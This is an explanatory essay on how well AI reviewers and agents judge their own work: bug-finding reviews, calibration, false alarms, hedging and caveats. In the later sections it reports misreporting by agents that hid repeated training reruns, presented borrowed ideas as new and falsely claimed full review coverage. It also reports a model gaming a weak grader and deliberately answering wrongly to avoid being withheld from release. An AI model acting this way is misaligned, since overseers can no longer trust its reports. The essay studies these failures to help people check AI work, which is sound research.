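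No result exists for the premortem prompt alone. Reber and colleagues pooled the questions from all 11 prompts and drew 25 per event, so if the prompts produced similar numbers of questions, only two or three of the 25 came from the premortem. The basketball prompts did not include a premortem, although one asked what would have to be true for the underdog to win. The premortem could have done much better or worse than the other prompts without changing the published figures. Since the researchers have released the models' output, anyone could score the premortem questions separately. Each prompt probably yielded 22 to 33 questions per event, which is enough for a rough comparison over 15 events.

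The study has other limits. The predicting model never saw the web pages used for the Metaculus forecasts, so it could have known what they contained about Spirit Airlines only from its training. Some disagreements on the basketball games may come from the scouting reports, which gave different figures for Iowa State's record. A second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points, but the gap stayed large. Most of the models were small, and a language model rather than a person decided which questions matched. Three other models also fell short of the shuffle on the basketball games, by 7 to 16 points.

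The study also weighted all the questions equally, so missing a trivial disagreement counted the same as missing one that would reverse the forecast. Reber and colleagues describe a test, CruxBench, that does account for importance. Eight models read the news about 293 questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and each named one smaller question that would be settled within 30 days. The researchers measured how much the market moved when the answer came out. The best model's questions carried 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for the best moment chosen in hindsight. This also suggests that models are poor at predicting what will matter.

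A more basic problem is that disagreement between forecasts isn't the same as error. If all 30 forecasts had wrongly assumed that Frontier had enough cash, the question would never have appeared among the cruxes. Premortems are meant in large part to find assumptions that everybody shares, so a model could do badly on this test and still run a useful premortem. The test is better at showing that a model's list of doubts may have little to do with what its own answer depends on.

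Comparing several attempts and holding a premortem can therefore reveal different problems, and someone with an important decision can do both. Suppose the charity's staff ask a chatbot, in five separate conversations, for a plan to move their donor records. If the plans differ on whether the new software will import the notes field, the staff know what to test before November. If all five assume it will, comparing them won't expose the assumption, and the staff need to imagine that 900 monthly donors got the wrong letter and ask what could have caused it.

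## Asking AI agents to find faults in finished work

An agent that looks for problems before it starts work still makes mistakes, so someone has to decide whether to accept the result. The cheapest reviewer is another copy of the same model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a reviewer estimates the probability that the work is correct, and whether its estimates improve when it has to look for bugs first.

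### One model as both programmer and reviewer

The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming jobs in which the correct solution changes 107 lines of code on average. Automated tests checked whether each patch (a set of code changes) worked. GPT solved 35 tasks, Gemini 22 and Claude 27.

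A separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. It could read the code but not change it. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it looked at the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps and considered whether the approach was sound and whether the programming agent seemed confused. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant of the final review, the instructions began "Your job is to find problems: edge cases, failure modes, gaps." The reviewer had to explore the code, look for flaws and report them before giving its estimate.

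| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Ordinary review afterwards | Bug-finding review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Looking for bugs made the reviewers less overconfident. Calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the patches that failed at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 45% for bug-finding reviewers. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

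The bug-finding reviewers' estimates were still poor. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Predicting each model's success rate for every patch, without looking at any of them, would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, drew a good objection. To make an identifier appear in search results, the agent had added one line to the list of fields that a search fetches. The ordinary reviewer saw that the line matched the entries for other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that a second function, which builds the reply, would still leave the field out. Anybody can check this by reading that function. The bug-finding reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

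Kaddour and colleagues chose that case to illustrate their point, but they also describe one where the method failed. A patch to a login service was also wrong, yet the ordinary reviewer gave it a 92% chance of being correct and the bug-finding reviewer gave it 85%. The bug-finding reviewer had mentioned "minor concerns" but thought they did not affect the main use.

### Doubting every patch or doubting the bad ones

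A drop in confidence helps a user choose which patches to check only if the drop is larger for patches that fail. To test whether it was, the researchers compared the two reviews of each patch and averaged the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | p-value of the difference | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
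|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, this was a uniform shift. Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, a form of recalibration, to GPT's ordinary reviews, which reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. Anyone with a record of past results could improve GPT's calibration more easily with a formula than with a second review.

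Chance could explain the shifts for Gemini and Claude. With 100 tasks, a success rate is accurate to within about ten points, so the models' measured overconfidence of 34 to 55 points is clearly real. The study provides much weaker evidence about whether they can tell good patches from bad ones, because that depends on the few successes. Gemini had 22, so moving a single success from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise its AUROC by about 4.5 points, most of the six-point gain in the table. If the true differences are as large as the measured ones, a new study would need roughly 270 tasks for Claude and 440 for Gemini to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

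Estimates made during the work show that a low ECE doesn't mean a model can tell which of its attempts will succeed. GPT's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters, and Claude's fell from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. At three quarters, GPT's ECE was 0.19, compared with 0.30 when it looked for bugs in the finished patch. Claude's was 0.19 halfway through and 0.21 at three quarters, compared with 0.24 for bug-finding. Yet average confidence in the attempts that would succeed stayed within five points of average confidence in those that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). Perhaps a half-finished repair looks doubtful whether or not it will work.

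When most work fails, almost anything that lowers the reviewer's confidence will improve ECE, because it brings average confidence closer to the low success rate. Suppose GPT had solved 80 of the 100 tasks instead of 35, and the bug-finding prompt had still lowered its average estimate from 73% to 61%. The prompt would then have widened the gap between confidence and success from 7 points to 19, and would have seemed harmful. As in the earlier example of 100 jobs, an assessor can have a good ECE even when it cannot tell successes from failures.

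Combining estimates shows the problem most clearly. Kaddour and colleagues took the estimates made before the work and during the ordinary review, then used either the lower or the higher of the two. The lower estimate gave the better ECE, 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, compared with 0.44 and 0.46 for the higher one. But the higher estimate gave the better AUROC, 0.68 and 0.65 compared with 0.57 and 0.54. Someone choosing by ECE would therefore have picked the rule that was worse at finding the bad patches. They say the more cautious estimate is usually right when the two disagree, but this is to be expected when at least 65% of the patches are wrong.

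For all three models, the estimates made before the work also separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, though none of the differences was significant. The researchers suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, because it might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

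### Faults that aren't there

A reviewer that has to find problems may invent them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) collected more than 700 small Python tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. Depending on the prompt, the models had to give only a yes or no, add an explanation, or add both an explanation and a corrected program. They could not run the code.

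On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 59% when also asked to explain, and 73% when also asked for a correction. On a larger set, the longest prompt raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from 26% to 36% on the first set. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement.

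Jin and Chen suggest checking such objections by running the original program and the model's corrected version on the same tests. If the original passes them all, the objection deserves less attention.

Newer models that can run code reject correct work much less often. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, at low, medium and high effort settings. All the patches had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant defect, not for style.

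Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and 25 at high effort. It rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting, so the extra effort helped it catch wrong patches without making it reject more correct ones. When Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, went from low to medium effort, it rejected 8 more of the wrong patches (15% of them) but also 5 more of the correct ones (14%). It had become about equally more likely to reject either kind, and its judgment improved only at high effort.

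Even at their best, the reviewers let through 45% of the wrong patches. But some of the patches labeled wrong may not be mistakes. A Claude model that checked the labels judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request did not require what the stricter test demanded. Without those 32, the sample was too small to show that high effort beat low effort. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software includes a reviewer of this kind, though their result does not make such reviewers look good.

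False alarms do more damage when an agent acts on them. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 212 real programming tasks where the human programmer's solution had contained a defect that was later fixed. Hidden tests showed whether the agent completed the task and whether it also avoided that defect. Some agents reviewed their finished patch with their software's built-in review command and fixed whatever they found. Others were told at the start to consider edge cases and details that the task did not mention.

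| Model | Method | Original task completed | Task completed and later defect avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No extra instruction | 179 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instruction at the start | 175 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Review afterwards | 148 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No extra instruction | 165 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Instruction at the start | 160 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Review afterwards | 145 | 76 |
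| Claude Sonnet 5 | No extra instruction | 127 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instruction at the start | 95 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Review afterwards | 121 | 39 |

After reviewing its own work, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the later defect on 12 more tasks but completed 31 fewer. Patel and colleagues think that a broad review finds real defects but also breaks things that worked. The agents had difficulty knowing what to look for, but they could repair the defects: five models fixed 91% of them on average when someone described the problem.

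Separating finding faults from fixing them would probably be safer. The reviewer could list faults without editing anything, and the agent would then fix them one at a time, rerunning the original task's tests after each fix. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better when told to think about edge cases from the start, though it completed four fewer tasks, a small loss. The same instruction hurt Claude Sonnet 5, so anyone choosing between the methods would need to try both on their own model.

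Counting false alarms is harder in a large project, where nobody has a complete list of the bugs. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole codebases, and at most 8.1% of the bugs they reported matched ones that maintainers had fixed. Most of the unmatched bugs were real, but they tended to be local mistakes, such as a wrong comparison, that the maintainers had not addressed. A low match rate may therefore mean that the reviewer raises minor issues rather than false ones.

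### A reviewer from another company

Models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own, which suggests giving the review to a different model. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with 25 tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% but GPT's 91%, so a different model can be more confident in a patch than the model that wrote it.

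Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and ran 900 reviews under ten conditions. A strong model from another developer did not score significantly better than the original model reviewing the work in a fresh session. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as one by each, within the limits of the experiment, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

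*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has similar findings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs, and then one of them reviewed and revised each draft.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

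Claude was the stronger writer, and letting GPT revise Claude's drafts made them significantly worse than leaving them alone. GPT's drafts improved almost as much when GPT reviewed them as when Claude did. Using a reviewer from a different company therefore doesn't remove the need to check which model is better at the task.

### Faults the agent already knows about

A reviewer who sees only the finished work cannot detect some faults, because the evidence for them is in the record of how the agent produced it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of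 that method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Their write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method several chances to score well by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

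In this case the agents did not need help thinking of a reason to doubt their results, because they had already written one in their notes. A premortem or a request for objections might have led them to include it in the report, but nobody tested that. Owen and Bye's team needed to read the transcripts to find it.

The log is just as important when the agent's task is itself a review. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,140 file reviews with 12 models and found that the agent left at least one file unopened in 68% of them. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, the report misleadingly claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. A report of "no problems found" is therefore worth little until someone, or a simple program, compares the list of files with the log.

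OpenAI is trying to train models to report faults in their own answers. After answering, the model is asked for a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have done, states whether the answer did each thing, and notes any uncertainties. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model earns a reward for an honest confession and keeps whatever reward it got for the answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce that reward. They expect models to confess honestly because doing so is usually easier than lying. A model that cheated on a test can show how it did so, and a grader can verify that more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults.

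In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the grader was a weaker model that counted badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader became worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same grader also judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

A later study compared the model before and after confession training, on kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered. The model's confessions hardly changed where it had behaved well. Where it had misbehaved, it more often said that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, instead of saying it was unsure, so its admissions became more informative. Confessions got worse in one test, in which the model was told that the developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving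 wrong answers without explaining that it had done so to stay below the limit.

These are OpenAI's early results on its own method, and Barak and colleagues call their account speculative. They also report that models are more likely to leave out a fault when it came from confusion than when it was intentional. This limits what confessions can do about overconfidence, since an overconfident model usually believes its work is right. The agent that wrote the Open Library patch probably had nothing to confess, because it had added the line it thought was needed. A reviewer found the mistake only by going on to read the second function.

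## How to tell an informative doubt from a ritual caveat

Suppose a bookshop chain has an AI agent check each branch's accounts against its bank statement every month, then report its doubts and the chance that the accounts are free of errors. The Leeds report ends, "Three card refunds, £212 in all, have no match because the bank statement stops on the 29th." The York report ends, "Some transactions may be in the wrong category, so please review these figures before relying on them." The finance manager can settle the Leeds doubt by downloading two more days of the statement. The York doubt could appear in any branch's report in any month. If it also changes neither the agent's estimate nor anyone's decision, it is a ritual caveat.

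Most doubts are harder to classify. Five checks can help a manager who receives forty reports a month decide whether the doubts in them are worth reading. They start with the most direct, comparing the agent's estimates with past results, and end with the one that takes the most work, planting errors.

### Compare the fall in confidence with the results

For each report, the manager asks the agent for its estimate, tells it to look for reasons the report might be wrong, and asks again. Once the company's accountant has gone through the accounts, the manager works out how far confidence fell on average for the correct reports and for the faulty ones. If confidence fell by 12 points on both, the shift was uniform, much as it was when GPT looked for bugs in its own code in Kaddour and colleagues' study. If it fell by 5 points on the correct reports and 25 on the faulty ones, the shift was informative.

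If the falls typically vary by about 20 points from report to report, she needs about 63 correct reports and 63 faulty ones for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. At forty reports a month, a fifth of them faulty, that takes eight months.

The size of the fall can also mislead when the first estimates were already good. A report that starts at 20% can fall by only 20 points, while one that starts at 95% can fall by 95. The manager should therefore also compare AUROC before and after the agent raises its doubts. Neither calculation can show whether the doubt about Leeds is sound, because both measure the agent's doubts over many reports.

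### See whether a formula does as well

Asking for doubts costs time and money, so the manager should find out whether recalibration would improve the estimates just as much. Platt scaling corrects a stated probability *p* with two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted to past results:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·p + b))

Suppose reports rated 90% have been correct 60% of the time, and reports rated 70% have been correct 30%. The fitted values are then *a* = 6.26 and *b* = −5.23, and the formula turns an estimate of 80% into 44%. As long as *a* is positive, the reports stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

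*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of confidence for 12 open-weight models answering open-ended questions. The models' stated percentages did worst. Platt scaling improved the calibration of the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, but calibration error was still larger where the models were less accurate.

To compare the estimates from before and after the doubting fairly, the manager fits the formula to each set separately, using half of the past reports. She then uses the Brier score to compare the two sets of corrected estimates on the other half. She has to correct both sets because, as with the hundred jobs, doubting can separate good work from bad and still leave the numbers badly calibrated. If the corrected first estimates score as well as the corrected second ones, the doubting did not make the estimates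 more informative, though it may still have turned up errors that the agent could fix. She will need to fit the formula again if the agent's developer releases a new model or the company opens shops abroad.

### Swap the caveats between reports

The manager can do the next check without waiting for any results. She cuts the caveats out of ten reports, shuffles them, and asks a colleague who knows the accounts to match each caveat to its report. Random matching would get one right on average, and four or more right only about 2% of the time. If the colleague gets seven right, most of the doubts are specific to their reports, but if only one is right, the agent is probably writing sentences like the one about York.

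She should use reports of the same kind and first remove any words that only repeat the report's heading. "Some York transactions may be in the wrong category" is easy to match to its report, but naming the branch doesn't make the caveat more useful.

If a colleague can match the doubts to their reports, the doubts are specific to those reports, but they can still be false or unimportant. In Jin and Chen's tests, models that rejected correct programs sometimes invented a requirement, and an invented requirement can be very specific. In Reber and colleagues' study of forecasting cruxes, asking for more specific questions hardly brought the questions closer to what the forecasts depended on. A colleague can also fail to match doubts that are informative. If the bank's export dropped the last two days of the month for every branch, all ten reports should carry the same warning.

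### Ask what the caveat changed

A doubt can be specific and still have no effect. The unmatched refunds should either lower the estimate for Leeds or lead the agent to fetch the rest of the statement. Often neither happens. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people with strong objections to their answers were as confident as people with weak ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a similar problem in work by Harsha and colleagues, where models stated about 94% confidence on average regardless of the quality of their explanations.

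The manager can test an AI agent for this by saving the conversation just before the final estimate, deleting the caveat from one copy, and asking for the estimate several times in each. If the estimates average 85% in both copies, the caveat made no difference to them. She can then check the log to see whether the caveat led to any action, such as another search for the refunds.

An agent could pass this check by taking five points off its estimate for every caveat, however trivial, so a changed estimate doesn't prove that the doubt was informative. Leaving the estimate alone can also be right. If the agent writes that £212 is too little to matter in a month with £90,000 of sales, it has given a reason for dismissing the doubt, and the manager can decide whether she agrees. For each doubt, she should expect the agent to change its estimate or explain why it didn't.

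### Plant errors in some reports

In the last check, the manager takes 100 reports that the accountant has confirmed as correct and adds an error to 50 of them, such as an invoice entered twice or a refund credited to the wrong branch. A second agent reviews all 100 without knowing which ones contain errors. It flags 45 of the 50 faulty reports and 30 of the 50 clean ones.

In this test, 60% of the flagged reports contained an error, but only because the manager had put errors in half of all the reports in the test. In real work, 20% of reports are faulty. The table shows what the same reviewer would do with 100 real reports.

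| | Flagged | Not flagged | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Share that are faulty | 27% | 6% | 20% |

The chance of an error rises only from 20% to 27% when the reviewer flags a report, but falls to 6% when it doesn't. The manager therefore learns more when this reviewer has no objection than when it has one. If only 5% of real reports were faulty, just 7% of the flagged ones would be.

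Counting flags also gives the reviewer too much credit, because it can flag a faulty report for the wrong reason. If it flags 60% of all reports in which it finds no real error, it must have found the planted error in about 75% of the 50 faulty reports (37 or 38) and flagged another seven or eight by luck. The manager can avoid this problem by counting a flag on a faulty report only if it names the planted error.

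The test has two other weaknesses. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which got past an agent that was trying to avoid them. And with only 50 clean reports, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 50% or 70% rather than the measured 60%.

### When a noisy reviewer is worth having

Whether to use this reviewer depends on how long a check takes and how long a missed error takes to repair. Suppose the accountant needs an hour to check a report and always finds the error if there is one. The next table shows the total hours spent per 100 reports on checks and on repairing missed errors.

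| Hours to repair a missed error | Check nothing | Check flagged reports | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 72 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 76 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 86 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 106 | 100 |

Checking only the flagged reports takes the least time overall when a missed error wastes between about 3.7 and 17 hours. The accountant should check no reports below that range and all of them above it. The largest saving, 24 hours per 100 reports, comes when a missed error wastes five hours, so each review is worth at most about 14 minutes of the accountant's time. An AI review is well worth buying at around 50 cents, the price of the bug-finding reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but a review that takes a colleague half an hour is not worthwhile.

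A doubt is more useful than a general caveat when the reviewer specifies where to look. An accountant can check "the invoice of 14 May appears twice" in two minutes, so following up takes little time even if the reviewer raises many false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the accountant keeps checking, although almost three in four flagged reports turn out to contain no error. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. If the accountant opens only half of the flagged reports, 11 of the 20 errors get through.

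### Whether hedging words track a model's uncertainty

Many reports contain no percentages, only hedging words such as "probably" or "I think". To test whether these words are informative, researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence from how consistently it answers the same question, and have a language model rate how certain the original answer sounds. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, with every level of internal confidence weighted equally. A model whose words always matched its internal confidence would score 1, and one that always sounded certain would score 0.5.

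In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found that five Google and OpenAI models never hedged unless told to, even on questions where their answers varied. When the researchers told the models to hedge if unsure, they scored how well the hedging matched each model's uncertainty. One model reached 0.70 on one set of questions, but most scores were below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and sounded sure of answers that varied.

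*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study a year later, reached much the same conclusion. It tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and scored how well the confidence they expressed matched their internal confidence. Without instructions to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, and no wording was consistently best. One existing method, which has the model set out facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, made the match worse, cutting GPT-4o mini's score on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.21. But prompts that told models to examine their own confidence and express it as part of the answer improved scores by up to 61%.

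All these scores depend on what people take the words to mean. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it is quite sure of, and a reader who knew this could still learn from it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set of questions and used it to predict the model's confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on other kinds.

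Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across different kinds of question, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When that category was left out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from whether it says "probably" or "I think". The bookshop manager could treat any hedge as a flag and test it with planted errors, as with any other flag.

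Other researchers are more hopeful. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected people's ratings of hedging phrases and used them to convert models' words into confidence scores. Most models did poorly, but with carefully designed prompts their words were competitive with other measures of confidence in calibration and discrimination. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models by rewarding them for stating confidence that matched the consistency of their answers, with extra weight on answers where the model had judged this match accurately. The extra weight improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, without reducing accuracy. A second step turned the stated confidence scores into suitable hedges.

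A model could score perfectly on these tests and still be badly overconfident, because the tests compare the confidence it expresses with the consistency of its answers, not with their accuracy.

### What caveats do to readers

Readers respond strongly to a hedge at the start of an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". A misplaced hedge can therefore lead people to reject a good answer. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" also suggests that readers don't interpret mild hedges precisely.

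A caveat that is the same on every answer may still help. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to count the beans or sweets in photographs of two jars. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had chosen to be right or wrong, and answered again. For some participants, all the advice ended with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

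On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice switched to wrong advice 56% of the time without the disclaimer and 44% with it. They switched to right advice 66% without it and 71% with it, though this rise could be chance. The disclaimer was identical for right and wrong advice, so the improvement must have come from the readers, who perhaps thought harder about the advice. In the jar task, the disclaimer did not reliably help people tell good advice from bad.

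Highlighting GPT-4o's least certain words gave readers more information but worked less well. On the logic questions, readers switched to wrong advice less often (38%), but they also switched to right advice less often (52%). The second drop could be due to chance, but the pattern looks like a general loss of trust.

People in this experiment answered only four questions, so they had no time to get used to the disclaimer. Results from everyday use are less encouraging. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. After an answer containing words of uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to simply carrying on, and 4% more likely to dispute the answer. These small differences may reflect the kinds of questions that lead chatbots to hedge. The records also don't show whether users checked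 elsewhere. On one chatbot, Grok, 62% of answers contained such words, and readers can't use a hedge that appears in most answers to decide which ones to check.

### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Organisations have long had a human version of the routine caveat. In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and many companies now ask someone in a meeting to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that arguing on request has the same effect as arguing from conviction, and tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

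In the first, four people separated by partitions discussed by computer how much to award the victim in an injury case. All of them favoured a low sum. The researchers controlled the messages, so each person saw two others agree and, in some groups, a third argue for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some people believed they were sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for them. People who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

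In the second experiment, from *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice working from a script. In one condition, the accomplice presented the dissent as a sincere view. In the other three, the experimenter had asked for the dissent, and the group either didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that it was the opposite, or knew that it was the same. Afterwards each participant listed as many solutions as possible. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. The devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument.

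Nemeth suggests that people treat someone playing a role differently because they can't change that person's mind. If so, listeners may discount even good objections when they know someone requested them. An AI reviewer told to find problems is in the same position as an appointed devil's advocate, though these experiments tested only people.

Nemeth and colleagues also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups reached the right decision. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon did measure success, in an experiment where groups tried to solve a mystery. In some groups, one member had the job of questioning assumptions and probing the others' reasoning, and these groups did much better than those without a devil's advocate (Roberto, 2012). The experiment had no sincere dissenter for comparison, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth and colleagues' finding that sincere dissent works better. Its devil's advocate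 also asked questions instead of defending the opposite view, and questions can bring out facts that other members already have.

A team with a member who really disagrees should therefore hear from that person first. When nobody disagrees, a questioner is probably better than nothing. Someone who has requested a list of objections can also ask which ones the reviewer still believes after the exercise.

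### When a general caveat is honest

The York caveat may be the best the agent can do. Suppose 80% of its reports are correct and it has no idea which ones. An honest agent would then tell every branch, "About one in five of these reports contains an error, and I can't tell which." That caveat would fail the swap test, but it is calibrated. If the manager insisted on a specific doubt for each report, the agent might just invent them.

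General caveats can mislead because readers may take them as evidence of care. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on people making decisions with a language model's help, supports this worry. When the model marked how uncertain it was about the relations within its answer, people clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI. They seem to have treated these markings as a substitute for checking. When the model marked uncertainty word by word, people agreed with it more often but were no better at spotting its errors.

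Chatbots also often suggest that they have checked a claim without showing that they did. Biswas and Lin found that 32% of the answers they examined referred to research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. Their program sometimes mistook other phrases for such references, but the gap remains large after allowing for these errors.

Whether a general caveat is honest depends partly on what the reader takes it to mean. "Please review these figures" in an agent's financial report could mean that the agent checked every transaction and still has doubts, or that it checked none. The report should therefore state the error rate and separately list what the agent checked, so that a manager can compare the list with the log. For example, it might say: "About one in five of these reports contains an error. I matched 312 of the 340 transactions to the bank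 statement and did not check the other 28."

The first sentence is as general as the old caveat, but the manager can base a decision on it. If she has no reviewer and a missed error takes more than five hours to repair, she should have the accountant check every report. From the second sentence, the accountant knows to start with the 28 unmatched transactions.
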